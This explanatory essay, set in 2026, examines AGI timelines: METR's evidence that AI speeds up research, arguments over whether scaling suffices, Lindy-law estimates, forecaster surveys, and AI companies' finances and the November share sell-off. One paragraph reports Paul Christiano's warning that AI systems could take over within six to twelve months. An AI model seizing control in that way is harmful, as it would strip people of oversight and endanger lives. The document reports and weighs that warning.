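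In *Updates from METR report*, the AI forecaster Tom Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models must do more useful research work, that work must add to total research effort without experiments holding it back, and the extra effort must produce better models. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage. They also count against the view that a lack of computing power for experiments would prevent even a doubling. But he thinks that limit could still apply later, and that some new methods may show their advantages only in larger training runs.

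For the third stage, Davidson points out that reinforcement learning had made some recent progress easier. If AI contributed less than METR says, something else must have made progress easier. That would also make future acceleration more likely, if the same kind of progress remained available.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Even if it is right, a year is enough time for several new models, but the finding would not support a forecast into the 2030s.

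Results from ordinary work give more reason for doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly at real research than on benchmarks. If so, a rising AECI score overstates how much more research the next model can do, which weakens the first stage of Davidson's loop. But Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so the best evidence against the feedback loop comes from different companies than the best evidence for it.

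### Could faster research produce a new paradigm?

Most of the speed-up METR found comes from people using AI as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions still mattered less, although there were signs that they would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

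One small experiment suggests the same division of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents unpublished research questions in machine learning. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and Anthropic has released better models since. Still, the agents failed to turn open questions into findings that experts accept, which is what a search for a new paradigm would need most.

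AI research is also easier to automate when the goal stays the same. An agent looking for a more efficient way to predict the next token can run a short training experiment and automatically check whether the loss falls, like running a test in programming. That check doesn't work for ideas that change the goal. LeCun's models, for example, predict abstract descriptions of a scene instead of tokens, so their loss can't be compared with that of a language model. For continual learning, a proper test might take months of work in a real job. A promising new method may also start out worse than the old one, which researchers have refined for years, so an agent rewarded for quick gains would drop it.

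AI could still help people find a new paradigm by making engineering easier. Suppose each unusual idea has a 2% chance of working and a team can build only one. If AI lets the team build ten, the chance that at least one works rises to about 18%. The team would still need enough chips to test all ten and enough judgement to recognise a good idea from a small trial. Khatri and colleagues found that such trials can mislead.

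The mathematical proofs that AI helped produce in 2026 are some evidence that it can contribute ideas. 80,000 Hours cites a problem that had gone unsolved for 87 years before AI helped settle it. But mathematicians can check a proof exactly, and researchers searching for a new paradigm would often have no such check. AI has been shown to help with real research, though outsiders can't verify how much. It has not yet been shown to discover a new way of learning on its own.

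## If a new paradigm is needed, how long would it take?

Nobody can reliably predict how long a new paradigm would take. It could arrive within a few years or take decades, so AGI isn't necessarily far off even if scaling won't suffice. The best-known estimate gives a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer within three years. But the method is very sensitive to its starting point, and other choices change the three years to eight months or twenty years.

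Hassabis's statements show that someone can accept one of the two claims without the other. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI still lacks several abilities, including continual learning, according to Fortune (2026). In October he nevertheless told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI within two to three years. Someone could also hold the opposite combination, believing that the current paradigm will reach AGI, but only after decades of building chips and power stations.

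### What the AAAI survey found

Critics of scaling most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that most academics in the field agree with LeCun.

The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Academics have less reason than company staff to promote the current paradigm, but they rarely see unreleased models or train models of comparable size.

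The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents answered questions only on the themes they chose. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, such as robots. Another chapter of the report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, drew 36%. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the result rests on roughly 150 to 260 people, who were probably more interested in AGI than the other respondents. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* nevertheless applied the figure to all 475. It also narrowed the claim from "current AI approaches" to large language models.

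The statement contained no date, so a respondent who expected the missing idea in 2026 and one who expected it in 2080 could both have answered "very unlikely". The survey is therefore evidence of whether researchers thought something was missing, but not of how long they thought it would take to find.

It is also unclear whether respondents counted reasoning models as a "current approach". The report's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as OpenAI was introducing its first reasoning models. AAAI's chapter on reasoning mentions such models as research that addresses the weaknesses of pretrained ones, so some respondents may have considered them a new approach. If "scaling up" meant only larger pretraining runs, the majority could be right without contradicting the companies, which have already added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. If it also included these methods,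 we don't yet know whether the majority's forecast is right.

RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents also considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI. In the section on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic. But it's hard to say what the 50% figure means for a neural network that writes its own symbolic programs, as GPT-6 Astra did when it built planners for unfamiliar games. No later survey seems to have repeated the question about scaling, so we don't know whether results like this have changed researchers' minds.

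### Predicting the next paradigm from the age of the last

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that the critics are right and language models can never become AGI. He then asks how large a change would be needed and how long ago the last change of that size happened.

Alexander thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, because the brain is one. LeCun wants to keep deep learning but drop language models, so on his view the missing idea is about as big as the transformer, which dates from 2017. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. That suggests a change as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

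He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The numbers follow from one assumption, that we are looking at the paradigm at a random moment in its life. Call its present age t₀ and its eventual lifetime T. The fraction of its life already over, t₀/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A successor comes within the next t years if T is at most t₀ + t, which means that the fraction is at least t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of that is

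P = 1 − t₀/(t₀ + t) = t/(t + t₀)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so t₀ was nine. The formula gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years, 50% within nine, and 90% within 81. Deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a 25% chance of a successor within a little over five years. Alexander concludes that people who think a paradigm is missing should still see a 25% chance of it arriving within three to five years. People who expect language models to reach AGI think that will take about as long.

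### How much depends on the starting point

Alexander's list of landmark discoveries offers other starting points. Starting from the last entry, test-time compute in 2024, gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within eight months, while starting from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, gives a 25% chance within about twenty years. Alexander chose 2010 and 2017 based on what LeCun and Marcus say is wrong. The date therefore depends almost entirely on whether they have identified the right fault, which the formula can't be used to check.

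The historical record is only a weak test of the rule. In 1975, the multi-layer perceptron was eight years old, so the rule would have implied even odds of a successor by 1983. Modern deep learning came 27 years later, in 2010. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 19% chance, so this one case doesn't refute it, but it does show that a successor can arrive decades after the even-odds date.

The estimated chance is lower if we assume that big changes arrive at random but at a constant average rate, so that the age of the present paradigm doesn't matter. Alexander's list has two changes of the relevant size, deep learning and the transformer, in the 59 years after 1967. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is about 10%, rather than 25%. Two events are far too few to establish a rate, and the list includes only discoveries that led to language models, so neither figure is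 very reliable.

Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than his formula implies, because AI has far more researchers than before and AI itself will soon help. But he also argues that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If so, most of the added researchers are improving the old paradigm, which weakens his case for a shorter wait. LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton have all founded companies to look for alternatives, but that search has much less money and computing power than work on language models.

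### From a new idea to AGI

The formula predicts when someone will invent a new paradigm, not when that paradigm will produce AGI. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that most of that time went into scaling up, which the industry has already done, so a company that believed in a new idea could give it enormous computing power almost at once.

Alexander is right about the computing power. With data centres that exist or are under construction, xAI or Meta could close even the 5,000-fold gap between RoboJEPA and Grok 4. But more than scale was missing in 2017. In his list, Alexander credits chatbots to a separate discovery in 2022, training on human feedback, and test-time compute came two years later. A new paradigm might need a similar series of additions before it was useful.

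A new paradigm would also need data. The web already held vast amounts of text when the transformer appeared, whereas RoboJEPA's developers expect further progress to depend on robot recordings that don't exist yet. The next method may not suit existing chips either. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, and graphics processors are best at parallel work. A system that had to finish learning from one experience before starting the next would leave much of the chip idle, unless many copies of it ran at once.

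Alexander's most optimistic claim is that a new paradigm would probably start at the level where language models stop improving, then advance at the same pace. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried ideas they already had. This assumes that the new system could inherit what language models know. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about this in the case of continual learning. One suspected that only practicality and cost were preventing it. Another replied that reinforcement learning can't turn a system that learned by imitation into a continual learner, which has to be trained that way from the start. If the second reader is right, a company would have to rebuild much of its system before it matched its own old models.

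Adding a development time of d years changes the formula to

P(AGI within t years) = (t − d)/(t − d + t₀)

for any t longer than d. The table assumes that the first new paradigm is the right one. If it had only an even chance of being right, every figure would fall, though by less than half, because a second new paradigm might also arrive in time.

| Size of the missing idea | Development time | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 10 years |
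|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (t₀ = 9) | None | 36% | 53% |
| Transformer | 2 years | 25% | 47% |
| Transformer | 5 years | 0% | 36% |
| Deep learning (t₀ = 16) | None | 24% | 38% |
| Deep learning | 2 years | 16% | 33% |
| Deep learning | 5 years | 0% | 24% |

So a sceptic about scaling can't dismiss AGI within ten years, even on the least favourable row. The chance of AGI within five years depends heavily on development time, about which there is almost no evidence. Most sceptics also aren't certain that scaling will fail. A sceptic might give the current paradigm a 25% chance of being enough and, if it is, a 60% chance of reaching AGI within five years. If it isn't, and the missing idea is as big as the transformer and takes two years to develop, the chance is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 34%.

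### What forecasters expect

The detailed forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team in the world with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The forecast for the AI researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which matters now that Anthropic and OpenAI have both paused some training.

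Their main new evidence is METR's report on Anthropic. From METR's figures, they calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then tried several ways of extending the trend:

| Method | Predicted arrival of the superhuman AI researcher |
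|---|---|
| Full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research judgement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first method relies on METR's estimate and the last two use Anthropic's own figures. At the low end of METR's range, with progress 1.3 times as fast as before and AI causing 80% of the gain, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.7. The methods also assume that research judgement will keep improving along the recent trend until it exceeds the best people's. If judgement needs a new way of learning, it will improve more slowly than that. Naam objects that OpenAI's data on real research tasks already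 show much slower growth between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicts.

Forecasts like these can change a lot in a few months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's forecast for automated coding, a lesser milestone, more than a year earlier. In February, METR published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the group's model, which predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032. The November update moved Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

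Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, warned in talks in November that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that he sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. His warning is about a possibility and isn't a central estimate of when AGI will arrive, so it can't be compared directly with other forecasters' medians. Mother Jones calls the idea an outlier and says that even most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

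Larger groups give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts, and AI Impacts is a research project that surveys authors of AI papers.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
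| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", which also has to pass a robotics test | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
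| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80%. A conditional median of 2050 therefore implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by that year, so the date by which they would give AGI even odds is later than 2050.

### Why the dates differ so much

Definitions and wording explain part of the spread. Metaculus forecasters add four years for the harder of their two milestones. In the AI Impacts survey, the dates for automating tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the time needed to deploy AI in the economy. But both questions asked what machines could do, not what employers would adopt, and an occupation is made up of tasks, so most of the gap seems to come from how people react to the wording.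 Sarma and colleagues also note that asking about the same milestone in different ways can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

The AI Futures Project's dates are about twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's, and definitions can't explain the gap. Lifland and colleagues define their second milestone as AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder to build than the institute's milestone, AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional. The institute surveyed its panel before METR's report appeared, but that probably accounts for only a few years of the gap, since Lifland moved his own date by about three.

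The rest must come from different beliefs about how AI will progress, including whether an idea is missing. No survey separates these beliefs, because AAAI asked about scaling without asking for a date, and the others asked for a date without mentioning scaling. Alexander's formula does show which dates go with which beliefs. If the missing idea is as big as deep learning and takes five years to develop, the formula gives a median date of 2047, 21 years after 2026. The superforecasters also chose 2047, though they may have had quite different reasons.

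A median before 2028 requires much more confidence in current methods. By the same formula, the chance of a new paradigm as big as the transformer between November 2026 and the end of 2027 is only about 10%, even with no development time. To reach 50% overall, a forecaster has to give at least a 44% chance that nothing is missing, and more if current methods might take until after 2027. Otherwise, the forecaster has to expect AI systems built with current methods to find the missing idea far faster than human researchers have found such ideas, in which case the age of the transformer can't be used to estimate the wait.

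## How much AI investment depends on AGI arriving soon?

Little of what AI companies have already spent depends on AGI arriving soon. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's sales covered about 96% of its operating costs, including research. The companies' spending commitments for the next few years are riskier, because they pay off only if revenue grows several times over. OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic. It lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and its sales have barely grown since.

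### Capital expenditure, run rate and valuation

Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings and chips. Accountants spread the cost over the years of use. A company that pays $10 billion for chips and expects them to last five years records a cost of $2 billion a year, even though it has already paid the full amount.

A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Four quarters at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would total only $68 billion. A run rate reflects fast growth sooner than ordinary accounts do, but it assumes that customers will keep spending at the latest pace.

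Reported revenue also depends on what a company counts. OpenAI adds its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. By that measure, its revenue stood at $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). In September, Axios had put the figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Part of the difference may come from sales through other companies' platforms, which OpenAI leaves out. Including them would give $61 to $63 billion, according to onvista's *OpenAI* (2026).

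A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, so a small deal can set the valuation of a private company. OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion on paper because investors reportedly paid $11 billion at that valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), for less than 1% of the company.

### What the two companies earn and lose

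Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The figures in the prospectus are much better evidence than leaks, because auditors must check the annual accounts and investors can sue over misleading statements. OpenAI filed for a listing in June, but AP (2026) reported that the filing was confidential, and the company has not released a public version. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

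| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.1 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (October) | $50 billion (November) |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at its listing | $1.25 trillion |
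| Computing commitments | Nearly $900 billion | About $750 billion by 2030 |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from its prospectus, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. OpenAI's quarterly figures come from an investor presentation described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Including staff pay in shares raises OpenAI's quarterly loss to about $13.5 billion, according to the *Financial Times* figures in Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*.

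Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, far smaller than the $80.7 billion total loss that headlines about the prospectus often gave. Most of the total is an accounting effect of the company's success. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, so the notes became more valuable as the share price rose. For example, if a $1 billion note converts into 100 million shares and the share price rises from $10 to $50, the lender's claim is worth $5 billion, and the company records a $4 billion loss without paying any cash. Such revaluation accounted for $72.4 billion of the total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

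The prospectus also lets readers separate what Anthropic spends on serving customers from what it spends on developing better AI. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.4 billion of that, or about 15% of revenue, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.9 billion, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If Anthropic had halved that research computing and sold just as much, it would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion.

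Today's products can cover their running costs and a good deal of research. But Anthropic couldn't safely cut its research unless its rivals did too, because customers would soon find a cheaper or better model elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The company's current sales don't depend on AGI, but on this reading of its prospectus, its long-term position depends on automating much of AI research.

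### Promises that run ahead of sales

The risk builds up in computing commitments. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether or not anyone uses it, but it sells mostly by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little notice. In June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company warns that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

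Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. In the first half of 2026, everything other than computing cost Anthropic about 49 cents per dollar of revenue. If that share stays the same, 51 cents of each dollar is left for computing, and the revenue needed to break even is

$103 billion / 0.51 ≈ $200 billion a year.

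That is about 2.5 times the October run rate. But $37 billion of the yearly cost comes from a contract with SpaceXAI that either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Without that contract, Anthropic would need about $130 billion, or 1.6 times the October run rate. Smaller contracts would add to both totals.

Growth of that size wouldn't require AGI. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue more than 12 times that of a year earlier, and it came from tools that still need supervision. But that revenue has to continue, and five customers supplied about a quarter of it. Computing costs also rose faster than revenue in the third quarter, turning a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss.

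OpenAI's revenue has further to grow to cover its commitments. It has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. onvista calculates that if revenue then grew 40% a year, the total for 2027 to 2030 would be $746 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI has promised to spend on computing. That would leave nothing for staff or marketing, although OpenAI also has about $130 billion in hand. The total depends heavily on revenue in 2027. If that only matched November's run rate of $50 billion, the total with the same growth would be $355 billion, less than half the commitments.

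The 40% path leads to about $288 billion of revenue in 2030. To earn that from $20-a-month subscriptions alone, OpenAI would need 1.2 billion paying subscribers, as many people as now use ChatGPT in a week. About 100 million people pay today. Advertising will help, but it brings in only about $3 billion a year so far. Most of the rest would have to come from businesses that pay for AI to do work they now pay people to do. Agents could do that work without meeting any strict definition of AGI, but they would need to be far more reliable than OpenAI's research agents are today.

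Valuations depend on even more growth. To return 10% a year on a $1.5 trillion valuation, Anthropic would eventually need to earn $150 billion a year in profit. If it keeps 30% of revenue as profit, that requires $500 billion in annual revenue, about six times its October run rate. By the same calculation, OpenAI needs about $420 billion, more than eight times its own run rate. The longer investors wait for those profits, the larger the profits need to be.

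### Can current revenue repay $725 billion?

The largest technology companies are spending much more than the AI laboratories. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count that Tom's Hardware reported earlier in the year. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Written off over five years, $725 billion comes to $145 billion a year, before electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together have a run rate of about $131 billion.

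Only part of a laboratory's revenue reaches the owners of data centres, so the two numbers are less close than they look. Anthropic spent 55% of its first-half revenue on computing. At that share, its $81 billion run rate would bring data centre owners about $45 billion a year, some of which would go to firms outside the big four. The $145 billion also covers only one year's investment. If the four companies invested $725 billion every year, the yearly charge would reach $725 billion by the fifth year.

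Other omissions from the comparison make the return on investment look worse than it is. Google and Meta use AI to choose advertisements, and Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to all kinds of businesses. Much of the return therefore doesn't appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's sales. Some of the spending also goes to things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The five-year life is a guess. If 60% of the money buys chips that last five years and 40% buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty, the yearly charge falls to about $102 billion. If better chips make the current ones obsolete in three years, it rises to about $160 billion. Rapid technical progress can therefore make an existing data centre a worse investment.

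These companies had large profits before the boom, so most could survive if the data centres earned less than hoped. But they no longer rely only on their own cash. Meta aims to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

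### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the money invested in AI companies returns to the investors as payment for chips, memory or computing power. When Anthropic went public, it also sold about $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Anthropic (2026). All of them supply at least one of these products or services. The shares carry no votes, so the buyers can profit from Anthropic's success without gaining control of it.

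A simple example shows why such deals worry investors. A chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and a $6 billion profit, and its share price may rise. In cash, however, it has spent $4 billion and now owns shares in its customer. The investment was a good one if the customer prospers, but if the customer fails and the shares become worthless, the chipmaker has lost $4 billion instead of making $6 billion.

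Anthropic's circular funding is small compared with its commitments, at $26 billion, or about 3%, of nearly $900 billion. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show a closer dependence. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a major shareholder. That was more than OpenAI received from all its customers, and investors made up the difference.

AI companies also depend on their suppliers' ability to borrow. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build data centres, and that capacity may arrive late or cost more if lenders lend less. Doubts about future sales can therefore make computing scarcer even for a company whose own sales are strong.

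### AGI in contracts and forecasts

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could earn its early investors at least $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, a system that matched people at every task could fail to qualify if it cost too much to run, while a very popular assistant with modest abilities might qualify.

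Under revised terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI was reached. But OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a reason to want a late one.

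Forecasts can affect funding without any such contract. Heavy losses seem worthwhile for a head start if investors believe AGI is two years away, but reckless if they believe it is twenty years away. An executive who needs to raise money therefore has a reason to predict that AGI will arrive soon. The money then buys chips that speed up progress, which seems to support the forecast. This does not show that any particular forecast is insincere.

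How companies spend their money can be more informative than what they predict. OpenAI may well believe AGI is near, but it can't count on AGI to cover next year's costs. Brockman, who expects AGI within a couple of years, told OpenAI's staff in an early December memo that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. The company was preparing for a stock-market listing at the time, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). It was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast in February.

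### The November fall in AI shares

On 5 November AI shares had their worst day in more than a year. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning it had fallen at least 10% from its recent peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia lost 9% during the day, AMD 15% and the data-centre company CoreWeave 12% (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*).

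Politics triggered the sell-off in AI stocks. Voters in the US midterm elections had backed limits on data centres, and investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow construction. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) also describes the losses as concentrated in companies tied to building data centres.

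Investors' existing doubts about whether AI spending would earn enough made the fall worse, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. Later in the month, The Business Times listed the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the pressures on AI shares. None of these causes was evidence that models had stopped improving.

Investors did not abandon AI companies altogether. Two weeks after the crash, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and by 3 December they were 45% above that price. In September OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and was still struggling to raise the money. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported in December that OpenAI's sales had stalled, many technology shares fell sharply again, while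 Anthropic's hardly moved.

Financial authorities had warned about such falls well beforehand. In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the valuations of AI companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp correction had grown. That month the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the boom with the dot-com bubble, but he thought a crash would do less damage to the financial system this time because companies were paying for AI mostly with their own cash. His argument is weaker now that data-centre builders are borrowing heavily.

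### What a crash would tell us about the technology

The strongest point in the investors' favour is that revenue has kept rising faster than expected. OpenAI's forecast of $35 billion for 2026 is 16% above its original expectation, even after a weak autumn. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources blamed that weakness largely on a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2, and a better model could reverse it. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in all of 2024, and at October's pace it now earns that much about every 42 hours.

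Investors can also lose money on a technology that works. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt, but the internet kept growing and later made use of the cables. AI companies could suffer similarly if competition drove prices down faster than usage rose. Most of the benefit would then go to customers rather than shareholders. Unlike cables laid in 1999, though, chips bought in 2026 probably won't still be useful ten years later.

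A crash could still delay AGI by slowing the growth of computing power. Flat spending would delay it by one to two years, and a collapse in lending would delay it longer. Such a collapse would hurt OpenAI more than Google, which can pay for research from its advertising profits.

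## Which public claims about AGI ran ahead of the evidence, and which fell behind it?

Company leaders have mostly overestimated how fast AI would progress, while most other forecasters have underestimated it. Musk, Altman and Amodei all made forecasts for 2025 that did not come true on time, and people who say AGI has already arrived either use definitions that are easy to meet or give none. AI researchers and professional forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics, on many benchmarks and in revenue. The underestimates are easier to establish because those forecasts usually included a number and a date.

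### Forecasts whose dates have passed

By August 2026, the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the twelve prominent predictions it tracks and counted four of the five as missed (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | The number of US radiologists rose 17.3% from 2014 to 2023 |
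| Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | In January 2026 he named the end of 2026 or 2027 instead |
| Altman | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Coding agents spread quickly, but general assistants did not |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Anthropic reported over 90% for its own code in September 2026 |

In the one success, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky bet Paul Christiano that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 points.

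One success in five is weak evidence about AI leaders' forecasts in general, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims and two of its verdicts are debatable. Amodei's forecast came true at his own company about nine months late. Whether Altman's came true depends on what counts as joining the workforce. The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted that coding agents would work more like employees in 2025, and its authors later judged this fairly accurate, noting that Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by that September.

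Musk has moved his predicted date for AGI later, but Hassabis has moved his earlier. In 2025 Hassabis estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he estimated two to three, which moved the latest date in his range from 2035 to 2029.

Altman's newest forecast has a date but no outcome that anyone could check. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he predicted in early December that expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027.

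### Announcements that AGI is already here

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced twice in 2026 that AGI had been achieved. R&D World reports that the first time, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Most people would expect more of AGI than such an app, and Huang himself put the odds of 100,000 of these agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

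Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said "AGI has arrived" again on 8 September, after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* suggests a commercial motive.

OpenAI made the weaker claim that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the idea of AGI in the 1990s, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first remark leaves open whether Astra is AGI. Under most definitions, a system that could do everything Goertzel can would qualify, even if it could do nothing more, but he did not say that Astra could do everything he can.

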